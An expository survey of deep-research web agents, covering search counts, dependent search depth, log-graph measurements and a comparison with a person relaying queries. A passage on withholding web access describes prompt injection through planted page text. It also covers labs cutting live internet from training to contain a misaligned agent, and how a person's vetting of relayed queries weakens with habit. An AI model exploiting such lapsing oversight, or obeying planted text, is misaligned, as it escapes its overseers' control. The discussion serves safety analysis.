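# Sequential search depth in deep-research agents, and whether a person running suggested queries can replace it

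## What a deep-research agent does, and what a person would take over

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches and reads the web in a loop, without a person at each step, until it gives an answer or a report. People use these agents for market analyses, policy briefs and travel plans with many constraints, and to find single facts on obscure pages. Retrieval-augmented generation, an older way of joining a language model to a search engine, typically runs one search on the user's question and has the model answer from the results. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the two by their workflow, which is fixed in retrieval-augmented generation and changes with the evidence in deep-research agents.

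In another arrangement, the *human relay*, the model has no access to the web. It suggests queries, and a person runs them and returns the results. Whether a relay can do as well as an agent depends especially on how often one search depends on the results of an earlier one.

### The search loop

Given a question, the model decides what to look up first and writes a query. A *retriever*, the search system that ranks documents for a query, returns a few titles with an extract from each. The model opens the pages that look useful and adds what it finds to its notes. In the simplest systems, the notes are the growing transcript of the run, which the model rereads before every step. In longer runs, the software condenses or drops the older parts. The model then compares the notes with the question. If something is missing and it hasn't used up its allowance, it writes another query. Otherwise,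 it writes the answer.

Suppose somebody asks which river runs through the town where the designer of the Skarrow Head lighthouse went to school. (This example is invented.) The model first searches for the lighthouse's designer, and an extract gives the name Isobel Tarrant. It then searches for Tarrant's education, opens a biography, and reads that she attended the grammar school in Melbrook. Finally, it searches for the river at Melbrook and finds the Aldwater. Each query after the first contains a name found in the previous step, so nobody could have written all three at the start without already knowing most of the answer.

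Now take a different invented question: which town has a lighthouse built before 1850, a museum of salt-making, and a football club that plays in green? The model can search for all three clues at once or in any order, then look for a town that appears in all three lists. Suppose the lighthouse and museum lists share two towns, Senwick and Port Arlen, and the football search returns nothing useful. The model then runs two more searches, one for the colours of each town's club, and has its answer.

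A *search call* is one query sent to a search engine. Opening Tarrant's biography was a tool call but not a search call, so a run usually has more tool calls than search calls. A *round* is one cycle in which the model decides what to do, sends one or more calls, and receives the results; papers also use "turn", "step" or "iteration". *Width* is the number of calls sent together in one round. *Dependent depth* is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each search after the first uses something an earlier one found.

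| | Lighthouse question | Town question |
|---|---|---|
| Search calls | 3 | 5 |
| Pages opened | 1 | 0 |
| Rounds | 4 | 2 |
| Greatest width | 1 | 3 |
| Dependent depth | 3 | 2 |

The town question took more searches but had less depth. Its depth was two rather than one because the last two queries used the names Senwick and Port Arlen. This is common with questions of this sort, because the clues are independent but a candidate has to be found before it can be checked.

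A *search budget* is the maximum number of calls or rounds an agent is allowed on a task, which may be more than it uses. In the lighthouse example, an agent with a budget of twenty search calls would have used three.

Search depth is a property of a particular run, and the question only loosely determines it. If the first page about the lighthouse had included a paragraph on Tarrant's schooling, the chain would have had two links. If the model had learned in training who designed the lighthouse, it could also have skipped the first search.

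In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of test questions for web agents grounded in Korean contexts, the lighthouse question would count as "multi-hop", since an intermediate finding leads to the next piece of evidence, and the town question as "parallel-branching", since the answer lies where several independent constraints meet. A survey by Shi and colleagues makes a matching distinction between ways of planning. In parallel planning the model breaks the question into sub-questions in a single pass, while in sequential planning each round of sub-questions builds on what the previous round returned. They also describe tree-based planning, in which the system explores several branches and prunes the poor ones. Parallel planning is quick, but it treats the sub-questions as independent, and when they aren't, some of them can't be answered. For the lighthouse question, a model planning in one pass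 would have to write something like "river in the designer's school town" before it had found the designer or the town.

### BrowseComp

Much of the evidence on search depth comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2025. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes these questions as deliberately hard for people and models alike, with short answers that a grader can check by simple matching. The paper introduces its own version of the benchmark, which pairs 830 of the questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. When the whole question was used as the search query, a standard keyword retriever put only 1.2% of the documents needed as evidence into its top five results, and the best of the newer retrievers managed 14.5%.

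BrowseComp questions are hard because of how people wrote them. According to *LakeQA* (2026), which reviews BrowseComp among other benchmarks, each writer started from a known fact and added qualifiers until only that fact fitted. The writer then checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer and that leading models of the day could not find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer had to add more criteria. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark, recruited annotators with degrees and experience in similar work and had each of them try ten BrowseComp questions as training. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and they needed only two correct answers to pass.

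By design, BrowseComp leaves out questions that a few searches can settle, which surely include most of what people look up. It also leaves out requests for a report, which have no single short answer. An agent's advantage on BrowseComp is therefore evidence about very hard questions and should not be taken as evidence of an advantage on everyday ones.

### The human relay, step by step

A relay hands over less than one might think. In its strict form the person fetches things and does nothing else.

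| Step | Deep-research agent | Strict human relay |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what to find next | Model | Model |
| Write the query | Model | Model |
| Run the query and return the results | Software | Person |
| Choose which pages to open | Model | Model |
| Open them and return the text | Software | Person |
| Keep notes | Model | Model |
| Decide to stop | Model | Model, unless the person gives up first |
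| Write the answer | Model | Model |

The model still decides what to search for, so having a person relay queries and results doesn't limit dependent depth. The model can use Tarrant's name in its next query whether software or a person passes it along. However, each round now also takes a person's time and patience.

This makes a relay quite different from a list of suggested queries that a person runs without reporting back. With such a list, the model never receives the results, so it can't use them to write later queries. The list would cover the first three searches of the town question but only the first search for the lighthouse, after which the person would have to take over the planning. A claim that an AI "only needs to suggest the searches" could refer to either arrangement, so it is worth finding out which is meant.

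In practice, people will also depart from the strict form of the relay. They may reword a query, skip results that look useless, or summarise a page to save copying it. Someone who knows the subject could well improve the search this way. But the person doesn't know which detail the next query will need, so a summary of Tarrant's career might leave out her school.

The amount of text a search returns affects accuracy even when no person relays the results. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues gave each model the top five results for every search, with each document cut off after 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appeared in the visible part of at least one relevant document. When they added a second tool that opened whole documents, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, although it opened fewer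 than two documents per question. Qwen3-32B, a weaker open model, gained about one percentage point. If a person pasted back only the search engine's extracts, the model would presumably miss a similar gain, and a stronger model would miss more.

### Why withhold the web at all

Some reasons for withholding live web access are practical. Results change from day to day, which spoils repeated experiments, and commercial search services cost money. Both problems led Chen and colleagues to build a fixed collection. Web pages can also contain planted text that a model may follow as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection, though a person who pastes whole pages back will pass on the planted text too. The most prominent recent reason is control. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company now trains its most advanced models offline,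 and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reported that Anthropic had cut live access for its internal evaluations two weeks earlier. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that a live connection helps to teach browsing but gives a capable, misaligned agent a way to affect systems beyond the company's control. OpenAI gave a fuller account in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a summary in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI holds that developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm. It gives three grounds for tighter control in research: the models have not finished their safety training and review, experiments can be larger than anything the public runs, and training involves huge numbers of actions that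 no person reviews individually. A relay would address the last of these, since a person handles every query, but OpenAI's models in training still write their own queries and read the results unaided, using a cached copy of the web. Models that move on to staff use can reach the internet again.

A cached copy is therefore an alternative to the relay, at least for questions that don't depend on recent news. It removes the live connection without slowing the search loop.

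The relay itself provides two protections. The person only runs searches and opens pages, so the model cannot submit a form or run code on somebody else's server. The person might also notice a strange query and refuse it, but this protection weakens with use. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents*, a short post about AI systems that only give advice, describes one route from tool to agent in which people consult the system often and always follow its suggestions. Someone who has already relayed forty queries in an afternoon is in roughly that position.

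### Whether a tool can keep up with an agent

The choice between an agent and a relay is a small case of an older dispute. In 2011 and 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a "tool" calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, who can use or ignore it, while an "agent" also carries out the action. When the action is a web search, the model in a human relay is a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

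The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of which is speed. As the other steps of a process get faster, the slowest step takes up more of the total time. By Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a share *h* of the original time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed.

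The other argument is that agents will also be better at learning and inference because they can choose their data. Choosing can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In the standard toy problem, every point on a line from 0 to 1 is labeled "no" below an unknown threshold and "yes" above it, and the learner has to locate the threshold. With labels for randomly chosen points, getting within a distance ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels. A learner that picks its own points can get the label at the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat with the other half. After *n* labels, the remaining interval has length 2⁻ⁿ, so the learner needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, that is ten labels instead of roughly a thousand.

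Gwern also argues that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, which turns it into a tool. He calls this proof trivial and adds the condition that the agent must have had enough data to learn when acting does not help.

The toy problem supports Gwern on the value of adaptive choice. Its ten questions form a chain of depth ten, because each depends on the answer before. The learner would need the same ten questions if a person read the labels out to it. The saving comes from choosing the questions, and in a strict relay the model still chooses them. Gwern's argument from inference is therefore strong against a one-off list of queries but has almost no force against the relay, although his argument from speed still applies.

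In reply to Gwern, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In his *GPT as an Intelligence Forklift* (2023), the "forklift" is the large model trained to predict text, and the agent is a layer on top, which may be another AI or a human being. He estimates that the forklift does 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5. His reason is that training on static text allows far more learning steps than a system could ever take if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak does not say that agents are useless or that people must stay in the loop.

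Chen and colleagues tested models from 2025 with and without the need to search. Given all the evidence documents for each question, GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.25%. When the models had to find the evidence themselves, using the best retriever in the study, their scores fell to 35.42% and 10.36%. The models differed much more in searching than in reading, and Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question even though the prompt told it to use the tool. A layer can therefore take little computation and still decide the outcome. These results count against reading Barak as saying that a good predictor is automatically a good searcher. They are not an argument against a relay itself, because a developer can train a model to search in a closed environment and then put a person between that model and the live web.

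The third position comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. His *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a question-answering system that builds a model of the world from data such as the text of the internet, but has no concept of itself in that model. Byrnes claims it would be competitive with any other type of AI. When a reader cited Gwern's essay as an objection, Byrnes replied that most of Gwern's reasons concerned systems that improve themselves, and that an oracle could guide people in improving it. He granted that this would be slower, but thought it would probably be good enough. He did not try to measure whether it would be, and he was discussing the redesign of AI systems, where a round might last weeks, so his reply applies to web search only by analogy.

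None of the three was writing about people relaying web searches, so these predictions are inferred from their views. On Gwern's view, the relay should fall behind agents as more searches depend on earlier results, because each search waits for a person, and users should switch to agents wherever they are free to. Barak's view suggests that the quality of the underlying model will matter more than who runs the searches, so a strong model with a person relaying its searches could beat a weaker model browsing alone. If Byrnes is right, the relay should reach much the same answers as an agent but take longer.

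These predictions conflict less than the tone of the dispute suggests. If the same model gets the same full results each round until it stops issuing queries, the relay and the agent should perform alike, apart from chance variation between runs. Any gap in quality has to come from rounds the person declines to run or text the person doesn't pass back. The town question takes only two rounds, so there is little opportunity for either, but there would be more in a chain of twenty dependent searches.

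## Counting an agent's searches and finding how many depend on earlier ones

Published figures for how much an agent searches range from less than one search per question to about 160, partly because people count different things. A developer may state a *capacity* (the longest run the model can sustain) or an *allowance* (the search budget on a particular test). Only logs of finished runs give the number of searches an agent uses, which is roughly the number of queries a person would have to run in a relay. Dependent depth, the smallest number of times the model would have to stop and wait for that person, is harder to find.

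### Capacity, allowance and use

Kimi introduced K2 Thinking, an open model, as able to make "up to 200 – 300 sequential tool calls" without human help. The announcement is roughly a year old, judging by its comparisons with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure is a maximum that includes opening pages and running code as well as searching. The calls also need not depend on each other, since 300 unrelated look-ups in a row would still be sequential. In a footnote, Kimi gives limits of 300 steps on the search benchmarks and 120 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but it gives no average for the calls the model actually used. The only count it gives from a real run is 23 interleaved reasoning steps and tool calls, on a PhD-level mathematics problem.

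In its developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google estimates that the standard agent might use about 80 search queries on a typical task, and that Gemini Deep Research Max might use up to about 160 on work such as extensive due diligence. The estimates are meant to help customers predict costs ($1 to $3 per task for the standard agent, $3 to $7 for Max), and Google does not present them as averages from real use. At the start of November 2026, the documentation still listed only these two versions, both from April.

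Google also caps a run at 60 minutes and expects most to finish within 20. Eighty searches spread evenly over 20 minutes would come every 15 seconds, but the documentation doesn't give the number of rounds, so readers can't work out the depth from it. Some of the searches must depend on others, because Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes an agent that reads its results, identifies gaps and searches again. Google's help page *Use Deep Search in AI Mode for in-depth research* says that Deep Search, a different product, "browses hundreds of sites". One query can return ten sites, so a few dozen searches might be enough to reach that number.

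An agent may use far less than its allowance. *TAEC* (2026) introduces a system that answers questions about documents with complex layouts, and its tests allowed 20 model calls per question. The system never made more than eight searches on a question, although a simpler agent in the same test was still gaining correct answers at nineteen. A tight limit can make the count too low. *PrimeSeeker* (2026) compares several collections of recorded agent runs, and one collection includes a small group of runs close to the maximum number of tool calls, perhaps because the limit cut them off. An average that includes runs cut off this way understates how many calls the agent would have made, so it helps to know how many runs hit the limit.

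The number of searches an agent makes also depends on its settings. *DeepStress* (2026) gave agents only a search tool, so every tool call was a search. Most of the specialised open models made few searches. Agents built on GPT models made few at low reasoning effort and many more at high effort, and they generally searched more when the experimenters made the documents worse. On science questions, *SciExplore* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 with search averaged fewer than two searches per question, while deep-research agents made many more. A search count for "GPT" or "Gemini" is therefore of little use without the product and effort setting.

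Small open models that researchers have trained to search are at the bottom of the range. Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, recorded three such agents, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, on short factual questions, questions that join several facts, and open-ended ones. They report averages between 0.05 and 2.15 search rounds per question. Dividing their total search calls by the number of answers gives somewhat different averages, the highest about three, but these agents search very little on either count. The longest run, at 186 rounds, came from a 3-billion-parameter model that usually didn't search at all.

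Long runs of this kind often do not contain a long chain of dependent searches. Pezzuti and colleagues found that the agents tended to alternate between substantially new queries and exact copies of earlier ones, probably because they were stuck. In contrast, earlier research they cite found that a dissatisfied human searcher typically gives up after two or three reformulations. A person running queries for a model would also be tempted to give up, and would be right to do so if the model were looping like this.

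### Fourteen million requests to a research service

Benchmark questions are unusual by design. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied the log of DeepResearchGym, a free search service that researchers can connect to their own agents. The service searches fixed copies of the web, which makes results repeatable. It received 14.44 million requests between June and December 2025. The log records each request's query, time, number of documents requested and sender's network address. It does not record which model sent the query, what the user had asked, or whether the final answer was right.

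The log also doesn't mark where one task stops and another starts, so Ning and colleagues had to infer the sessions. They sampled about 200,000 queries, paired each with the query nearest in time from the same address, and had a language model judge whether the two belonged to the same research task. They then trained a small classifier on those judgements, which reproduced 94% of the labels in a held-out set. To divide the full log into sessions, they compared each query with the latest query in every open session from the same address and added it to the session with the closest match. If none was close enough, or ten minutes had passed, they started a new session. This produced 3.97 million sessions.

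Of the agents' sessions, 47.77% contained a single query. Of the sessions with more than one query, 90.32% had ten or fewer. In older logs of people searching the web, sessions averaged 1.7 queries and 77.6% contained just one, so the agents searched more than people do, though not enormously more.

The agents searched quickly. In a sample of sessions with two to ten queries, the session-level median gap between steps was 17 seconds for fact-finding, 14 for questions that needed reasoning and 13 for how-to questions. When Ning and colleagues counted every gap individually, 56.12% were ten seconds or less and 89.21% were under a minute. The gaps include the model's thinking time and any network delay. A typical session in the sample lasted 26 to 40 seconds, depending on the kind of question.

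A language model also sorted each step by how the query had changed. In 37.07% of steps the agent moved to another aspect of the topic, in 21.76% it narrowed the query, and in 9.02% it broadened it. The remaining 32.15% were near-repeats of the previous query, with an average overlap of 78% in the documents returned. In fact-finding sessions, the share of near-repeats rose to 42.68% by the ninth step. Some of the repeats may have been deliberate checking, but a raw count of searches includes many that returned few new documents.

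To find out whether later queries drew on earlier results, Ning and colleagues reran the logged queries and looked at the words each query added to the previous one. Their measure is

share traceable = (new words that appear in earlier results) ÷ (all new words)

Suppose an agent searches for "Skarrow Head lighthouse designer" and then for "Isobel Tarrant education". The second query's new words are *Isobel*, *Tarrant* and *education*. If the first search's results contain the name but not the word *education*, the share of new words that appeared in earlier results is two thirds. Across the sample, this share averaged 54.35% when the comparison included all earlier results and 48.54% when it included only the latest ones. Queries that narrowed the search had the highest share, 78.35%, and near-repeats had the lowest, 20.92%.

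The 54% is a share of words, so it doesn't mean that 54% of searches depend on earlier ones. The measure can understate dependence because it requires an exact match, which misses paraphrases, and because it gives a score of zero to any query with no new words, which lowers the average. It can also overstate dependence, since an ordinary word like *education* can appear in a page of results by coincidence, or the agent may have taken it from the user's question, which the log doesn't contain. Comparing the new words with results from unrelated searches would show how much of the 54% is chance. Ning and colleagues themselves say that a match does not establish that the results caused the new query.

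The sample of users is narrow too. The requests came from 558 addresses in 25 countries, and about a sixth of them, 2.49 million, came in a single week, so a few heavy users could have shaped the averages. Many users were presumably testing or training agents. Ning and colleagues checked whether the log was mostly benchmark traffic and found that fewer than 0.4% of a million sampled queries closely resembled a question from four well-known benchmarks. But BrowseComp wasn't one of the four, and an agent working on a benchmark question usually searches for fragments of it, which may not resemble the whole question.

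The way the sessions were put together may be the most serious problem for measuring dependent depth. A chain of dependent searches changes subject at nearly every link, so a classifier that compares only two queries could well have started a new session between "river at Melbrook" and "Isobel Tarrant education". The method would then break up the long chains, which matter most for a relay. A manual check of 100 sessions found nearly all coherent, but a chain cut into three coherent pieces would pass that check. The log is good evidence that most agent traffic on this service came in short, fast bursts, but weak evidence about how long the chains get on hard questions.

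(One term in the study invites confusion. Its "retrieval depth" is the number of documents an agent requests per query, usually one, five or ten, and has nothing to do with dependent depth.)

### Working out the depth of a run

Measuring dependent depth takes more than a list of queries. For each search one has to know which earlier searches supplied something it used; call these its *parents*. A search without parents has a depth of one. For any other search *q*,

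depth(*q*) = 1 + the greatest depth among its parents

and the depth of the run is the greatest depth of any search in it. The invented run below answers the lighthouse question less tidily than before.

| | Query | Result | Parent | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skarrow Head lighthouse designer | Isobel Tarrant | None | 1 |
| 2 | Isobel Tarrant school | Nothing useful | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Isobel Tarrant biography | Grammar school in Melbrook | 1 | 2 |
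| 4 | Melbrook grammar school former pupils | Confirms Tarrant | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | River at Melbrook | Aldwater | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Melbrook river name | Aldwater again | 3 | 3 |

The run has twice as many searches as the tidy version but the same depth. Search 3 is hard to classify because it takes Tarrant's name from search 1, but the model would not have sent it if search 2 had worked. If a retry counts as depending on the search that failed, search 3 has a depth of three and the run has a depth of four. The definition used here doesn't count that as a dependency, since the failed search found nothing to use. In a relay, though, the person would still have to report the failure before the model tried again, so a run can need more rounds than its depth indicates.

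### How SearchAtlas turns a log into a graph

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this work, which is slow to do by hand for a hundred searches, and has the most direct measurements of depth. Its software turns the log of a run into a graph of points joined by arrows. There is one point for the original question, one for each query (together with its results and any pages the agent opened from them), one for the final answer, and one for prior knowledge, which covers anything the model supplied from its training or guessed.

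An arrow, or *edge*, from one item to another means that something available at the first visibly contributed to the second. In the run above, an edge from search 1 to search 3 would mean that search 3 used Tarrant's name from search 1. An edge also runs from the question to any query that addresses one of its requirements. If the model had remembered who designed the lighthouse, the edge to its next query would come from prior knowledge. Sang and colleagues also draw an edge from a failed search to the retry if the failure is visible in the log.

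An ordinary program first extracts the queries and results, detects failures such as blocked pages, and connects the question to the queries that mention its requirements. A language model then examines the queries one at a time, using the question, the reasoning the agent wrote just before the query, and the earlier queries with their results. It has to cite a sentence or a passage for every connection it proposes. When several earlier searches contain the same fact, the software keeps the fewest searches needed to explain the query and prefers the most recent. It never connects queries from the same round, because neither could have used the other's results.

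Splitting the job up like this matters. When Sang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to draw whole graphs in one go, it found only about 4% of the correct edges.

To check the full method, people drew graphs for 100 runs, in which five agents each answered the same twenty questions. Two annotators labelled each run independently, and a group of five authors settled disagreements. The finished graphs contain 4,109 queries and 7,432 edges. On average, 89.5% of the software's edges also appeared in the human version, and the software found 85.2% of the edges people drew. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.860 out of 1 and stayed above 0.81 when each of three other language models replaced GPT-5.2.

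That score slightly overstates how well the method measures depth, because it includes the edges from the question, which are easy to find and scored 0.957. The edges that carry evidence from a search to a later search or to the answer scored 0.769. The software missed about a fifth of the edges the annotators marked, and about a fifth of the edges it marked were wrong. These errors can change the measured depth, since a missing edge can split a long chain and a false one can join two short chains, but the check scored only individual edges. The annotators also worked from the same logs as the software, in a tool that displayed candidate parents for each query. Their agreement with the software is good evidence that it finds edges in a log much as a careful person would, but neither had access to anything the log left out.

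### What the graphs show about depth

Sang and colleagues applied the method to 1,350 runs by five agents. Three are open models trained to search: WebSailor, Tongyi DeepResearch and MiroThinker, which was trained to keep going for hundreds of tool calls. The other two agents use GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B in Tongyi's scaffold, the software that runs the search loop around a model. The table gives results for 150 questions from BrowseComp and 70 from WebWalker-Hard, whose questions require moving through websites.

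| Agent | BrowseComp: median points | Median depth | Correct | WebWalker-Hard: median points | Median depth | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker | 103 | 26 | 39.3% | 8 | 3 | 78.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 67 | 16 | 49.3% | 16 | 3 | 84.3% |
| Tongyi scaffold with GPT-5 | 21 | 3 | 45.3% | 8 | 2 | 81.4% |
| WebSailor | 27 | 6 | 14.0% | 8 | 2 | 68.6% |
| Tongyi scaffold with Qwen3-32B | 6 | 2 | 4.0% | 5 | 2 | 44.3% |

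The points are probably not all searches. In the 100 graphs that people checked, each has exactly three points that aren't queries: the question, prior knowledge and the answer. Sang and colleagues don't specify whether the medians in the table include these three, but they appear to. The Qwen3 version has a median of five to seven points on each of the three benchmarks, while its checked runs had a median of three queries. If so, MiroThinker made about 100 searches on a typical BrowseComp question and the GPT-5 version about 18. The correction matters more on WebWalker-Hard, where eight points would mean five searches.

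Each depth figure is the average length of the two longest paths in the graph, but the paper doesn't make clear whether a path includes the question and the answer. A depth of 26 is large either way, but a depth of two might mean two dependent searches or only one. Retries may also add to the depth, because Sang and colleagues exclude them when measuring branching but don't mention excluding them when measuring depth.

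In the table, search depth on BrowseComp is about a quarter of the number of searches for MiroThinker and Tongyi DeepResearch, and about a sixth for the GPT-5 version. Most searches therefore did not lengthen the longest chain. They checked other candidates, followed leads that went nowhere or gathered independent clues, and some could in principle have been run at the same time. A person running MiroThinker's searches for it would still have had to run about 100 on a typical question, and the model would have had to wait for an answer at least two dozen or so times before it could continue.

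For four of the five agents, 29% to 39% of the queries on BrowseComp combined results from more than one earlier search. Those queries in particular would be worse if a person passed back only the latest finding and the model no longer had the earlier ones.

Depth fell sharply on WebWalker-Hard, from 26 to 3 for MiroThinker and from 16 to 3 for Tongyi DeepResearch. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with Sang and colleagues' description of depth as a relatively stable signature of an agent. They attribute the differences between question types to the structure of the questions. Their classifier labelled almost all of BrowseComp "sequential", like the lighthouse question, and almost all of WebWalker-Hard "parallel", like the town question. But the classifier's instructions also count a question as sequential if its answer is an obscure item that meets many varied constraints. BrowseComp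 questions are written to have such answers, so the label is not evidence that every one of them contains a long chain.

A question's structure also doesn't determine how an agent will search. *SciExplore* found no correlation between the number of hops in a question and how difficult agents found it. It attributes this to human experts narrowing their searches step by step with filters and names, while agents often guess an answer and then try to verify it. An agent that guesses well can skip the intermediate searches. For example, if it suspected the river was the Aldwater, it could start at Melbrook and work backwards.

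### Deep graphs and right answers

The GPT-5 version had the highest accuracy of any agent over all three benchmarks, at 58.1%, although its median depth was never more than 3. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 57.4%, only two fewer correct answers out of 270, and did better on both BrowseComp (74 correct against 68) and WebWalker-Hard (59 against 57). The GPT-5 version led overall because of DeepSearchQA, a benchmark that mixes sequential and parallel questions. It got 32 of 50 right there with a median depth of 3, while Tongyi DeepResearch got 22 right with a median depth of 18.

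Two agents with the same scaffold reached about the same accuracy with very different amounts of searching. If GPT-5 needs only a chain of three where another model needs sixteen, choosing the model could save the person relaying queries more work than any improvement in how the queries are run. But a shallow graph isn't good in itself, since the Qwen3 version's graphs were even shallower on BrowseComp and it got only 4% of the questions right.

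Sang and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of the searches predicts a correct answer better than the amount of searching. They gave each agent's runs a graph score based on how well the evidence fitted the type of question, whether the question's requirements appeared in the searches that supported the answer, and how much the answer relied on unsupported prior knowledge. They measured how often a correct run outscored an incorrect one, where chance gives 0.5. On BrowseComp the graph score reached 0.855, against 0.775 for a model that used only the number of queries, pages visited, log length and repetition. On the sequential half of DeepSearchQA the figures were 0.844 and 0.553, so the model without the graph score did little better than chance there.

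A graph of searches can be coherent and still support a wrong answer. In one BrowseComp run, the Qwen3 version linked the clues to the singer Bruno Mars without evidence, then kept collecting material about him while its results contradicted the question. The run scored well because its searches were coherent. A person reading the results as they came in might have noticed the contradiction.

*FORT-Searcher* (2026) measures dependence by retrieval effort instead of by counting links. It finds the chain of dependent searches that took the most effort, which is closer to the work a person would have to do in a relay. In a sample of 400 successful runs, the answer tended to appear later when this chain took more effort. The sample contains no failed runs, so it can't show whether the high-effort chains were worth following.

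### Dependencies that leave no trace

The graphs include only dependencies that are visible in the log, as Sang and colleagues acknowledge. Dependencies probably go missing most often when the model rules out a candidate. Suppose the two candidates in the town question are Senwick and Port Arlen. The model checks Senwick first, finds that the club there plays in red, and then searches for Port Arlen's club. The software would connect this query to the earlier lists, because the words "Port Arlen" came from them, but the model sent it because of the Senwick result. Unless the model wrote that reason down, the graph is missing an edge and the run looks shallower than it was.

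Inference can hide a dependency in the same way. In one of the runs that people checked, a query contained the year 2012, which the model had inferred and which appeared in none of the results. The annotation rules assign such a year to prior knowledge. If the model calculated it from a date in an earlier result, the search depended on that result, but the graph omits the link and so breaks the chain. The model can also use earlier findings to choose which clue to pursue next, then write a query using only words from the original question.

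OpenAI does not normally release its models' full reasoning, so the logs may contain less of GPT-5's reasoning than of the open models'. If so, the software had less evidence for linking the GPT-5 version's searches, which could make its graphs look shallower than they should and account for some of the gap between 3 and 16. Missing reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the GPT-5 version also made far fewer searches, and the software can still trace a name to an earlier result without the reasoning.

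The software can also overestimate search depth. When two earlier searches contain the same fact, it credits the later one, which may make the chain longer than the one the model followed. It may also credit a result that the model could no longer see. In its benchmark runs, Kimi hid all previous tool outputs once the input exceeded the model's limit. After that, K2 Thinking could use those results only through what it had written about them.

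An experiment could test whether a search needed a particular earlier result, which can't be determined from the log. The experimenter would stop a run just before the search, remove that result, and let the model continue. If the model still writes much the same query over several attempts, the search did not need the result, even if the query and the result share words.

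## Judging the evidence that more searching gives better answers

Agents that search more tend to score higher on hard questions, but most published comparisons also change the model, the time it spends reasoning or the search engine, and any of these could explain the difference. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the search budget. In these experiments, scores on very hard questions rise substantially as the budget grows and then level off, much sooner for some agents than for others.

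### One query or many

The simplest alternative to a chain of searches is a single search. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests by Chen and colleagues, searching with the whole question found at best 14.5% of the evidence in the top five results, or about one of the six documents each question has on average. Finding the documents is most of the difficulty, since GPT-4.1 answered 93% of the questions correctly when it had them all.

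Reading further down the list of results is not a practical substitute for searching again. The top 1,000 results still lacked almost a quarter of the evidence, and at the collection's average document length they would total about five million words.

The same data allow a fairer comparison between lists of similar length. With the best retriever, GPT-5 averaged 21.74 searches per question and received five results from each, or about 109 results, some of them presumably repeats. Those results included 78.98% of the evidence, against 47.7% for the top 100 results of the single query. With BM25, the standard keyword retriever, GPT-5 found 61.70% of the evidence, while the top 100 results of the single query contained only 4.7%. GPT-5 clearly found much more by writing new queries than it would have by reading further down the single query's results. GPT-4.1 used its searches less well, finding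 36.89% of the evidence in about 43 results, which may be no better than the first 43 results of the single query.

None of this shows that the later queries needed the earlier results, since a model that wrote all its queries before searching might have found as much. When Chen and colleagues built their collection, they had GPT-4o split each question into self-contained queries, about seven per question. But they used those queries to gather distracting documents, and did not test how well a model could answer from the results. That test would show how much of GPT-5's advantage came from searches that built on earlier results and how much came from asking in several ways.

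### Comparing models and reasoning settings

In the BrowseComp-Plus results, the models that searched most were generally the most accurate. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, made more than 20 searches per question, while Qwen3-32B and Search-R1, an open model trained to search, made fewer than two. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that more exhaustive searching gives better outcomes. But at its highest effort setting, gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, made more searches than GPT-5 with the same retriever (23.87 against 21.74) and got half as many questions right. Strong models search more but are also better at other parts of the task, so a comparison between models can't show how much of their accuracy comes from searching more.

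Comparing one model with itself at different reasoning-effort settings removes that problem. Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of gpt-oss model at each of the three settings available.

| Model and effort | Searches with BM25 | Correct | Searches with best retriever | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, low | 1.89 | 4.11% | 1.87 | 13.37% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium | 13.72 | 16.39% | 13.64 | 29.88% |
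| gpt-oss-20B, high | 26.87 | 21.08% | 23.87 | 34.58% |
| gpt-oss-120B, low | 2.06 | 9.52% | 2.21 | 24.94% |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium | 9.73 | 23.73% | 9.64 | 37.59% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high | 19.45 | 28.67% | 18.35 | 42.89% |

With BM25, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 4% to 21% as its searches increased from 1.9 to 26.9. Most of the gain came from moving from low to medium effort, which added about 12 searches and 12 percentage points. Moving from medium to high added another 13 searches but fewer than five points. The other three comparisons in the table show the same pattern.

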